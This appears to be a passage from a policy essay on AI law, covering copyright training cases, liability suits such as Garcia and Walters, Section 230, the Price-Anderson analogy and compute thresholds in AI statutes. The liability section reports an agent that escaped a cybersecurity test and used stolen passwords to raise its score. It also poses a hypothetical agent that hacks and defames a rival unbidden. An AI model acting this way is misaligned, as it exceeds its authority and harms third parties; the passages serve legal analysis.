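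In return, Anthropic obtained a release that covers only its past copying of the listed books. Authors kept any claims about Claude's output and about Anthropic's conduct from August 25, 2025 onwards. Anthropic did not have to delete or retrain a model. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval Anthropic Copyright Settlement* notes that owners of books missing from the list gave up no claims.

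Such a deal can change behaviour even though no judge has to follow it. To be eligible, a book needed a standard book number and a timely copyright registration, so authors have learned that registration can be worth thousands of dollars. Developers have learned to keep records of where their data came from and to avoid pirate sites. At $3,000 each, the 10.8 million works in the New York litigation would cost about $32 billion. A news article is worth far less than a book, but the comparison helps explain why a defendant might prefer to negotiate.

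However, the $3,000 would be a poor basis for negotiating the price of training. Anthropic paid it for pirating the books, and under Alsup's ruling it could have lawfully trained on the same titles by buying and scanning used copies.

### The licensing loop

Copyright owners have another way to turn private deals into law. If a few AI companies pay publishers for training data, perhaps only to avoid being sued, publishers can show a court that a market for such licences exists. If the court then counts unpaid copying as harm to that market, fair use becomes harder to prove, and more companies decide to pay. James Gibson described this process in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007), long before anyone licensed books to train chatbots. The process is a form of increasing returns, because each licence makes further licences more likely.

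The early stages of a market for AI training data are already visible. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rights holders' group, argues in its October 2026 brief in the OpenAI case that "robust" licensing markets exist. It cites deals such as Amazon's with The New York Times and Universal Music's with Stability AI. EFF has put the market for training data at $2.5 billion, "even though using that data is almost certainly fair use".

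One objection is that the argument is circular. Any unpaid use deprives the owner of a fee the user might have paid, so if the lost fee counts as harm, the market factor will always favour the owner. But the owner is entitled to the fee only if the use is unfair, which is what the court must decide.

In 1994 the federal appeals court for New York ruled against Texaco, whose scientists photocopied journal articles for their files. The court conceded that counting lost licence fees risked circular reasoning, and said it would consider only licensing markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Publishers already sold photocopying licences through a clearing house, so the lost fees counted. In 2006, in a case about concert posters reproduced in a book on the Grateful Dead, the same court added that an owner cannot block a transformative use by offering to sell licences for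 it.

Judges in the AI cases have split on whether lost training fees count as market harm. Bibas held that harm to "a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted in Sag's 2025 critique of the ruling, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*). He also required Ross to show that no such market was likely, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees, and Chhabria's reason was that the argument is circular. In Brinsa's account, the appeals court in *Ross* based its finding of market harm on the substitute for Westlaw, so its ruling gives little support to counting lost training fees.

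Stein must follow both the Texaco ruling and the Grateful Dead ruling because his court is in New York, so lost training fees should matter only if he finds that training is not transformative. That makes the loop weaker than it first appears. The deals are also mixed evidence, since they often cover other things, such as fresh articles or the right to display excerpts. Still, companies may keep paying no matter what courts decide, because contracts renew and departments form to manage them.

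If payment became compulsory, the largest developers could most easily afford it. A rule meant to protect writers could also protect Google and OpenAI from competition by universities, startups and open-weight developers, and the two companies might come to defend it.

### Work with no human author

Another copyright question is who owns what AI produces. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The Copyright Office refused. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

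The appeals court relied on provisions of the Copyright Act that don't fit a machine. A copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, may pass to a surviving spouse, and belongs initially to the author, who must therefore be able to own property. The court did not decide how much a person must contribute, but stressed that people can still hold copyright in works they make with AI's help. The Copyright Office thinks prompts alone usually don't give a person enough control to count as the author. Jason Allen, who says he used at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning picture, has sued over the office's refusal to register it.

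The rule that copyright requires a human author has little effect while people are closely involved in most valuable work. It would matter more if a system could write, score and produce a film from a one-line request, because anyone could then copy the film freely. Studios would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the human contribution, which the Copyright Office has no good way to check. They might also rely more on secrecy, contracts and subscriptions. Human writers would not necessarily benefit, because AI-written novels that anyone may copy for free are hard to compete with.

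The problem is more serious for inventions. In 2022 another appeals court held, again in a case brought by Thaler, that only a human can be an inventor under patent law. If an AI system found a drug with no significant human contribution, a company might be unable to patent it and so unwilling to pay for clinical trials. So far a scientist has usually contributed enough to be named as an inventor, but that becomes less likely as AI systems do more of the research.

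The judges in Washington knew that their rule might remain in force after its assumptions stopped being true. They mentioned Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and said Congress and the Copyright Office would have time to deal with such machines when they arrived. This division of labour is sensible if Congress acts in time, but similar reliance on Congress left the *Brulotte* royalty rule in place for decades.

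### Germany and Britain

European law depends less on how judges weigh factors. EU countries have copyright exceptions that let people copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, though owners can usually opt out of commercial mining. In a case that the photographer Robert Kneschke brought against the nonprofit LAION, German courts have held that these exceptions cover its dataset for training image generators, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026).

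A Munich court reached the opposite conclusion in November 2025, in a suit against OpenAI by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics of nine songs almost word for word. The court concluded that the models themselves contained copies of the lyrics and that the mining exception did not cover those copies.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, holding that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store the pictures. Getty had dropped its claim about training for lack of evidence that any of it took place in Britain. The two cases involved different models and different evidence of memorisation, so the rulings conflict less than they seem to.

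Britain also differs on authorship. Under a 1988 statute, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation. This rule would handle a film made from a one-line request more easily than American law does. It doesn't settle whether such a film deserves protection, and the British government has considered abolishing it.

### What became of the Betamax ruling

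*Sony v. Universal* (1984) is a useful case for judging how long an early copyright ruling on a new technology can last. Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax video recorder in 1976, when few homes had one, but millions did by the time the Supreme Court ruled.

The Court held, by five votes to four, that recording a broadcast programme at home to watch later was fair use. The same majority held that a company that sells a copying device is not liable just because some buyers infringe, provided the device is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The second holding did not depend on tape or television, so makers of computers, music players and many other devices could rely on it.

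Congress then left the 1984 ruling in place but passed laws under which a device could pass the ruling's test and still be illegal. In 1992 it required makers of digital audio recorders to pay royalties and include copying controls. In 1998 it banned tools designed mainly to break digital locks, even if some buyers would use them lawfully, and required new analogue video recorders to respond to a common anti-copying signal.

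In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court narrowed the 1984 ruling. The case concerned file-sharing software that people used overwhelmingly for piracy. The lower courts had ruled for the distributors because the software also had lawful uses. All nine justices disagreed, because the distributors had encouraged infringement and tried to attract former users of Napster, a service that had already lost in court. But they left the 1984 test in force. It still mattered in 2026, when the Court ruled that knowing about subscribers' piracy was not enough to make Cox, an internet provider, liable for it.

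The core of *Sony* has lasted more than forty years, though later law changed how it applied to particular products. It was never strictly a frozen rule, because the film industry soon made a lot of money from videotapes and stopped trying to reverse it. A ruling that AI training is fair use could follow the same course. Companies would build on it until a ban on training was unthinkable, and Congress might then add payments or technical controls for particular uses.

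### Which rulings would matter for far more capable AI

Most of these cases are about money. If Stein rules against OpenAI and the remedy is damages or a licence fee, training will cost more, some smaller developers may drop out, and writers will receive some of the money. None of that determines whether a powerful system is safe or who controls it. Such a ruling may also matter less over time, because developers increasingly train models on data that other models generate and on tasks with checkable answers, which use fewer copyrighted works.

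Remedies could change this, because American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. If a court adopted the Munich view that a model contains the works it memorised, it could in principle order a developer to stop distributing the model or to destroy it. On that view, publishing a model's weights would distribute copies to everyone who downloaded them, and no later order could recall them. Few judges would want to destroy a system that millions of people use, but the threat alone would strengthen the plaintiff's position in settlement talks.

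Market dilution and human authorship are the doctrines most likely to fit capable systems badly. Both rest on assumptions about how much machines can do without people, which is steadily changing as the technology improves. A strict dilution rule could make the best systems the hardest to train lawfully. The authorship rule could deny protection to most new work, or survive mainly as a formality in which a person claims authorship of what a machine made. Judges can adjust the dilution theory case by case while it is unsettled, but they have much less room to change the authorship rule, because courts have interpreted the statute itself to require a human author and only Congress can amend it.

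## Early rulings and statutes on liability for harm from AI

Copyright lawsuits mostly concern people whose work was used to build an AI system, while other lawsuits concern people harmed by a finished system. Plaintiffs in these other lawsuits ask judges to adapt older bodies of law to AI.

| Route | What the plaintiff must show | What AI makes uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and caused the harm | Which harms a developer should foresee, and how much care is reasonable |
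| Product liability | A defective product caused the harm, often with no need to prove carelessness | Whether software is a product, and whether its words are part of it |
| Defamation | The defendant published a false and damaging statement, with some degree of fault | Who is at fault when no person wrote the statement |
| Agency | Someone caused the harm while acting on the defendant's behalf | Whether software can be an agent in the legal sense |

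Defendants may also have a constitutional defence to any of these claims if courts treat AI output as protected speech.

### A chatbot as a product

In April 2023 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. He grew deeply attached to a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, where the founders had developed the underlying technology.

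In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. Like the judges in the Backpage case, she ruled before trial and took the allegations as true.

The company argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive what its chatbots write. Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared its chatbots to video games and social media, which courts protect, but it did not explain why words assembled by a language model express anyone's ideas. Conway left open whether AI output is protected.

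On product liability, Conway held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design, rather than from ideas or expressions, which courts generally don't treat as products. Garcia had complained, for example, that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway also held that the company owed users a duty of care because it had released something that created a foreseeable risk it could control.

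*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the line between design and expression illusory because nobody can describe the app's defects without discussing what it says. It also warns that any company supplying a model to other businesses might become liable for whatever those businesses build. Conway's order was narrower. She let the claim against Google proceed because Garcia alleged that Google had helped build its technology into the app and had supplied computing suited to Character AI's needs. Publishing technology that others imitate would not have been enough.

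The free-speech group FIRE notes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the company had no automatic right to appeal before trial. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the order. Even so, many later suits use the same argument about design.

In February 2026 a California judge grouped at least nine suits against OpenAI under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (California Superior Court, 2026), so one judge's early rulings could shape all of them. In April a federal judge refused to pause a related suit over a murder-suicide, partly because what OpenAI knew about the risk to other people might differ from what it knew about self-harm, the Daily Journal reported. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the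 complaints. The states filed them separately, so eight courts may rule on the same arguments.

Conway's distinction should be easier to apply to AI agents that take actions than to chatbots, because an action such as a bank transfer is not an idea. It would be hardest to apply to a system that causes harm by persuading people, because the complaint would then be entirely about the system's words.

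### False statements with no human author

OpenAI won the first American judgment on AI defamation. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary included the false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist worked out within 90 minutes that the claim was wrong.

In May 2025, a Georgia trial court ruled against Walters in his defamation suit against OpenAI. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes the three separate grounds for the ruling. First, a reader who knew that ChatGPT made things up, and had seen its warnings, would not have taken the claim as fact. Second, Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was less careful than a reasonable publisher, let alone evidence of the greater fault that public figures must prove. Third, he admitted that he had suffered no loss.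 The court also rejected his argument that releasing a system known to make mistakes is negligent in itself, because a developer would then be liable for every error, however careful it was.

The case was too weak to settle much. The point about warnings may also apply less often as AI improves, because people check a source less when it is usually right. Warnings help even less when someone receives a false statement in an email and never sees the chatbot that wrote it.

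Stronger cases are under way. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, wants more than $100 million from Google because an AI summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it. Customers cancelled contracts, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google* (2026), in which the conservative activist Robby Starbuck says that Google's AI invented crimes and attributed them to him. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge left the novel questions open, including Starbuck's allegation that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model. Starbuck says he learned this from the chatbot itself. The ruling may not mean much, because Delaware makes it unusually easy for a suit to survive a motion to dismiss, as the legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer point out in *Can AI Libel You*.

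In a preliminary ruling, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI summaries, according to *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet* (Belanger, 2026).

### Who is the agent?

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, a company that helps employers screen applicants, and was rejected every time. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer.

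In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Employers had allegedly handed Workday part of their traditional job, deciding which applicants to reject. In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over forty so that they could join the age claim.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, counts *Mobley* among four landmark cases and describes Workday as "held liable", but Judge Lin ruled only that the claims could go forward. The agent in the case is also Workday itself, not its software. *Mobley* shows that a vendor may share an employer's legal duties under discrimination law, but it does not decide who is responsible when software does something nobody asked for.

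Courts have usually treated software as a tool of whoever uses it. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

None of these decisions binds another court. The American ones all come from trial judges, and most decided only that a case could continue.

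### Does Section 230 cover what a chatbot writes?

Section 230 protects a service only for information that comes from another "information content provider", which the statute defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If a developer is even partly responsible for creating a chatbot's answer, the developer is itself a provider of that answer and the immunity does not apply.

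*Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, finds that nobody clearly fits this definition. The user did not write the answer, the developer did not choose its words, and the model is not a legal person. The phrase "in part" eases the problem, because the developer need not be the only creator.

Defendants can argue that a model learned everything from other people's writing and responds only to users' prompts. Courts have protected both search engines that show extracts from web pages and "neutral" tools that people use unlawfully. Wilkinson's practical argument in *Zeran* also applies, since OpenAI cannot check every answer, just as AOL could not check every post. Collin Walke, a privacy lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025), expected courts to extend the protection as far as possible.

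One of Starbuck's lawyers answered in the Daily Journal that if a falsehood did not exist until a chatbot published it, it cannot have come from anyone else. People also build their sentences from words they have heard or read before, and they are still responsible for what they say. Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it does not protect AI output.

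The case against immunity is strongest when a chatbot invents facts and weaker when it accurately quotes a defamatory web page, as a search engine might. Summaries fall in between, and they are becoming more important. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), on The Volokh Conspiracy, counts nine American suits over AI libel by June 2026. In the two newest, the plaintiffs complain that AI summaries overstated real allegations.

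In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg held in *Bouck v. Meta* that Section 230 did not protect Meta for material it had helped to create. Investors who had lost money in a stock fraud advertised on Facebook alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text and made some of the images. The same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. In 2024, another ruling from the same federal district held that a platform keeps its immunity when it uses generative AI to moderate posts, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

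The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost. Federal law bars many state-law claims based on false statements about securities, and Seeborg ruled in June that it barred their suit because of the same argument that had defeated the Section 230 defense. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, predicts that the June ruling will get much less attention than the March one. The best-known ruling against immunity therefore comes from a case that failed, and the law firm Katten had already cautioned in its *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) that other courts need not follow that ruling.

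Congress could settle whether Section 230 immunity covers generative AI with a one-sentence law. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to deny that immunity, but Senator Ted Cruz objected and blocked it. The first appeals court to rule on the question may therefore have as much influence as the *Zeran* court did.

### Shields and duties

Legislators don't have to wait for judges. Some have tried to protect developers from lawsuits, and others to make lawsuits easier to win.

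| Measure | Effect on liability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act, US Senate | Shields developers when professionals such as doctors use their AI, if the developers publish technical documents and were not reckless | Introduced in 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444, supported by OpenAI | Would shield developers of the largest models from liability for disasters, such as $1 billion of property damage, if they published safety reports and were not reckless | Illinois enacted a different law, on audits, in July 2026 |
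| AI LEAD Act, US Senate | Applies product liability to AI systems and lets victims sue developers | Introduced in 2025 |
| California AB 316 | Stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously | In force since January 2026 |
| California's companion chatbot law | Requires safeguards against suicidal content, and lets injured users sue | In force since January 2026 |
| Minnesota's nudification ban | Bans AI tools that make sexualised images of real people | Enacted in May 2026 |

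A federal liability shield would be the hardest of these to reverse, because the companies it protected would defend it and could rely on a filibuster to block repeal. A law that imposes a duty on companies faces opposition from the start. In *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General reports that Elon Musk's AI company challenged the ban days before it took effect, though a federal judge declined to suspend it.

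In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Dickinson (2026) argues that legislators should do neither. On this view, fraud is still fraud whatever tool someone uses, and general rules that judges apply case by case have outlasted many technologies. Statutes written for one technology tend to lock in its early form and favour the large companies that help draft them. The history of Section 230 supports this. But judges can develop the law only if cases reach them, and *Garcia* ended in a settlement. Lawsuits also offer little help with a disaster that costs more than the company responsible can pay.

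### Europe replaces a rule from 1985

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives, which are laws that member states must write into their own legal systems. One, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people harmed by AI sue for negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. Member states and industry resisted, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

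The other proposal, the revised Product Liability Directive, passed. It replaces a law from 1985 and applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. Lawyers had argued for decades over whether the old law covered software. The new one expressly covers software, including AI systems, but not free open-source software supplied outside a business. A victim does not have to prove carelessness, and if the technology is too complex for the victim to prove a defect, a court may presume one. Makers also remain responsible for defects that appear after the sale through updates or further learning under their control.

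The Commission's own review had called the old definition of a product unclear in 2018, so the revision took about eight years. The new law also has gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data. It excludes property used solely for work and purely financial losses.

### The nuclear precedent

The Price-Anderson Act is probably the closest precedent for a liability shield that covers AI disasters. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors, but manufacturers and electricity companies would not risk bankruptcy over one accident. A government study in March 1957 estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers would cover only $60 million per plant.

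That September Congress passed a temporary solution, the Price-Anderson Act. Each operator would buy the $60 million of insurance, the government would pay the next $500 million, and nobody would owe anything beyond that. The $560 million total was 8% of the damage in the study's worst case. Congress set the arrangement to end after ten years because it expected insurers to gain experience in that time.

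Congress has renewed the act, originally a ten-year measure, ever since, usually with changes. An amendment in 1966 made operators give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident, so that victims would not have to prove fault. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a pool funded by the industry. If the damages from an accident exceed one plant's insurance, every reactor owner in the country must contribute. Congress raised the maximum contribution from $5 million to $63 million per reactor in 1988. It renewed the act again in 2005, and a spending law in March 2024 extended it by forty years, to the end of 2065, 108 years after it was first passed.

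Each nuclear plant now carries $500 million of insurance, and the pool brings the total to about $16 billion. For damage above that amount, victims depend on Congress, which has promised to consider further help. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has come to several times that $16 billion.

The cap is a subsidy, because operators do not pay to insure the losses above it. Economists have disagreed widely about its value:

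- Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated $21.7 million per reactor per year in 1990.
- Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected that calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million.
- The Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008, less than 1% of the cost of the electricity.

The range is wide because nobody knows the odds of a catastrophe. Suppose an accident would cost $100 billion, $84 billion of it above the cap. The subsidy is then worth $84,000 per reactor each year if the annual chance of an accident is one in a million, and $8.4 million if it is one in ten thousand. Estimates for AI would be even less certain because AI has no comparable record of accidents.

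Defenders of the act can point to the response to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. Insurers quickly opened a local office and paid living costs for families who had left their homes. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the industry pool has never had to contribute. The pool also gives every operator a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld the cap, partly because it considered assured payment a fair substitute for the right to sue for more money than a bankrupt company could pay.

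Critics reply that the industry still has the temporary help it needed in 1957, and that a company with capped losses has less reason to prevent the worst accidents. The expiry dates put less pressure on the industry than they seemed to, because reactors licensed before a deadline kept their protection if the act lapsed. Congress still used several renewals to move costs from taxpayers to operators, an opportunity it has now given up until 2065.

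In 2024 the researcher Cristian Trout proposed a system similar to Price-Anderson for AI catastrophes, with strict but limited liability for developers and compulsory insurance. Price-Anderson is a better precedent for this plan than for a liability shield alone, because it came with insurance, federal licences and inspectors, whereas the Illinois bill mainly required published reports.

### An agent that nobody told to do it

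Suppose a drug wholesaler asks an AI agent to find cheap refrigerated storage. A rival has booked all the nearby space. The agent finds the rival's password in an old data leak, cancels the booking, and emails the rival's customers that the rival is closing down. Nobody told it to do any of this. A hospital company's vaccines spoil, at a cost of $40 million, and the rival loses $160 million of business.

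Hilbert describes an incident in which an AI agent, run with its safety filters off in a cybersecurity test, escaped the test environment and used stolen passwords to enter an unrelated company's systems. The agent was trying to improve its test score, and it took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

| Doctrine | The hospital's $40 million | The rival's $160 million |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Recoverable if the risk was foreseeable and someone was careless | Usually not recoverable |
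| Product liability, as in *Garcia* | Recoverable if the agent's design was defective | Usually not recoverable |
| Defamation | Not recoverable | Recoverable for the harm from the emails, if someone was at fault |
| Agency, with software as a tool | Same as negligence | Same as negligence |
| Agency, with software treated like an employee | The wholesaler pays | The wholesaler probably pays |
| Revised EU directive | Not recoverable, because the owner is a company | Not recoverable |
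| A scheme like Price-Anderson | Paid without proof of fault, up to a cap | Paid only if the statute covers financial loss |

The hospital has a reasonable claim. Its lawyers could argue that a safer design would have required the agent to get a person's approval before using a password that nobody had given it. After the incident in Hilbert's article, a developer could hardly call such a theft unforeseeable. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has argued, in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That defence would not apply to the hospital's case, because no human criminal was involved.

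The rival's position is much worse. American courts seldom award damages for careless acts that cause only financial loss. California's supreme court applied that rule in 2019 to businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak emptied a neighbourhood. Laws against hacking and sabotaging contracts cover financial loss, but they generally require intent, and no person intended this. If a human employee had done the same thing to help the wholesaler, the employee's intent would count and the wholesaler would probably have to pay. Under current doctrine, using software instead of an employee could remove most of the liability.

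Hilbert would trace the harm to the people who chose the system's goal, training and safeguards, and divide responsibility among them. That works for claims of carelessness but not for claims that require intent, because someone who decides to seek cheap storage does not thereby intend to break into an account. California's AB 316 does not fill this gap, because it bars the defense that the AI acted alone but still requires the rival to have a valid claim. A legislature could fill the gap by treating an agent's acts as those of the business that uses it.

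Even then, the wholesaler might not have $200 million. Companies can also limit their losses by putting a risky activity into a separate firm with few assets. Claims Journal reports that in July 2026 Delaware officials proposed a new legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms run autonomously by AI. If such a firm had the same limited liability as an ordinary corporation and no duty to carry insurance, the hospital and the rival could win in court and still collect almost nothing.

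## What today's AI laws assume about the technology, and which have already been rewritten

Delaware's officials must define a firm run autonomously by AI before they can give such firms legal personhood. Every AI statute needs similar definitions. Legislators tend to base them on the systems they know, and one set of definitions already no longer fits the technology.

### Rules for predictive AI meet chatbots

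Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, most AI rules concerned systems that make one kind of prediction, such as which borrowers will repay a loan. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways general-purpose AI, which is not trained for one particular job, differs from these systems: it is a poor target for regulation, it is hard to evaluate, it raises new legal problems, and many companies share in making it.

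Hiring shows why the first two matter. A company builds a tool to predict which applicants will stay for at least a year. It trains the tool on the records of 9,000 past employees and holds back the records of another 1,000. Because the company already knows which of those 1,000 stayed a year, an auditor can run the tool on their records, count the mistakes and compare the error rates for men and women. A second auditor who runs the same test will get the same figures.

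If a manager instead pastes 50 applications into a chatbot and asks for the best five, the auditor has much less to check. The chatbot's developer trained it to predict text, so there is no set of correct answers held back to test it on this job, and its picks may change with the manager's wording. Other customers use the same model to write bedtime stories and computer code, which carry quite different risks. A rule for the whole model can refer only to what these uses share, mostly technical facts such as the model's size.

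The new legal problems include copyright, defamation and help with making weapons, and each has its own body of law and experts. Responsibility also becomes harder to trace when one company trains a model, another adjusts it and a third builds it into a product. Under American product liability law, the supplier of a component that isn't defective usually isn't liable for harm caused by the finished product. But adjusting a model changes the component itself, so a court may be unable to separate one company's work from another's.

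Some bills confuse predictive AI with generative AI. Wang and colleagues give the example of New Mexico's HB 60, which covers systems that generate content but requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind their outputs. A credit-scoring tool has such factors, like income and missed payments. A language model has billions of numerical weights, and listing them would not explain its outputs. New York's original RAISE bill made the opposite mistake by defining AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", although its rules on stolen model weights were clearly meant for generative AI. The amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, covers systems that infer from their input "how to generate outputs", which fits chatbots and agents better.

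Wang and colleagues would rather regulate how people use AI than the techniques behind it. A rule that names a technique encourages companies to switch to another. For example, when the EU regulated crops made with recombinant DNA, some seed producers turned to causing random mutations with chemicals or radiation, a method that may be just as risky.

Colorado has moved towards regulating uses. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the state's new law covers technology that processes personal data and produces rankings or other output that helps to make decisions about individuals. The manager's chatbot would probably count if its ranking materially influenced who got the job, and so would a far more capable successor.

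But a rule about uses works only if there is a user to regulate. In the incident Hilbert describes, the AI agent that escaped its cybersecurity test had no customer and no approved application. Wang and colleagues accept technical triggers as a last resort, where rules about use are impractical, the risk is severe and comes from the technology itself, and the benefits exceed the harm. Catastrophic risk from the most capable models is the obvious candidate, and legislators have used technical triggers there.

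### What brings a model under the law

AI laws' requirements usually take effect when the computing used to train a model passes a threshold, measured in FLOP (individual calculations). Developers can estimate this figure before they start training, and it is less open to dispute than a test of how dangerous the model is.

The EU's AI Act, as quoted in the European Commission's *Article 51*, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also impose these duties on a model below that threshold, using evidence such as its number of parameters and the kinds of input it handles.

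California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the computing threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and adds a revenue test. Every developer above the computing threshold must publish basic facts about a model when releasing it, and must report critical safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's amended RAISE Act has the same two tests.

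| Law | Computing test | Revenue test | Who can change the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | None | The Commission can change the computing test, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million for the heavier duties | The legislature, with yearly official advice from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million for the heavier duties | The legislature, with yearly official reports from 2028 |

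The revenue test assumes that a powerful developer sells something. A well-funded laboratory that kept its best model for its own research might have no revenue. In California, it would have to report incidents and make honest statements about risk, but it would not need a safety plan. It also would not have to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, even though it would use the model only internally.

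Illinois follows the same template but adds an audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with its part on safety plans. The auditor therefore mainly checks whether a company has a plan that meets the law and follows it, so a company with a weak plan could pass.

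Requiring yearly audits also assumes that models change little within a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. An eleven-month-old audit report might describe how a company handled a much smaller model than its latest.

California's definition of catastrophic risk should remain useful longer than these triggers because it doesn't depend on how the model works. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder or theft if a person did it. A court doesn't have to decide whether software can intend a crime.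 The definition's weakness is that the harm must come from a single incident. If an AI agent stole $10 million from each of 200 companies, the total would be $2 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 200 separate incidents, each below the threshold.

### The same ability with less computing

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. Suppose a model that can give expert help with a biological weapon needs just over 10^26 FLOP to train today. If that requirement falls threefold a year, a model with the same ability will need about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, well below the American threshold. After three years it will need about 3.7 × 10^24, which is also below the European threshold.

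The threefold rate is an illustration, and it may be too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, February 2026) gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | FLOP needed after three years | Time until it is below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (low end of Ho's range) | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3 years 4 months |
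| Threefold (illustration) | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2 years 1 month |
| Tenfold (Ho's best guess) | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1 year |
| Fiftyfold (high end of Ho's range) | 8 × 10^20 | 7 months |

Other estimates vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a rate of two to six times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research group that has long warned about advanced AI, reaches its headline figure by giving subjective weights to different levels of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many AI tests on one scale, and its direct estimates range from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. Ho also led the work behind the best guess, so this paper isn't independent support for it.

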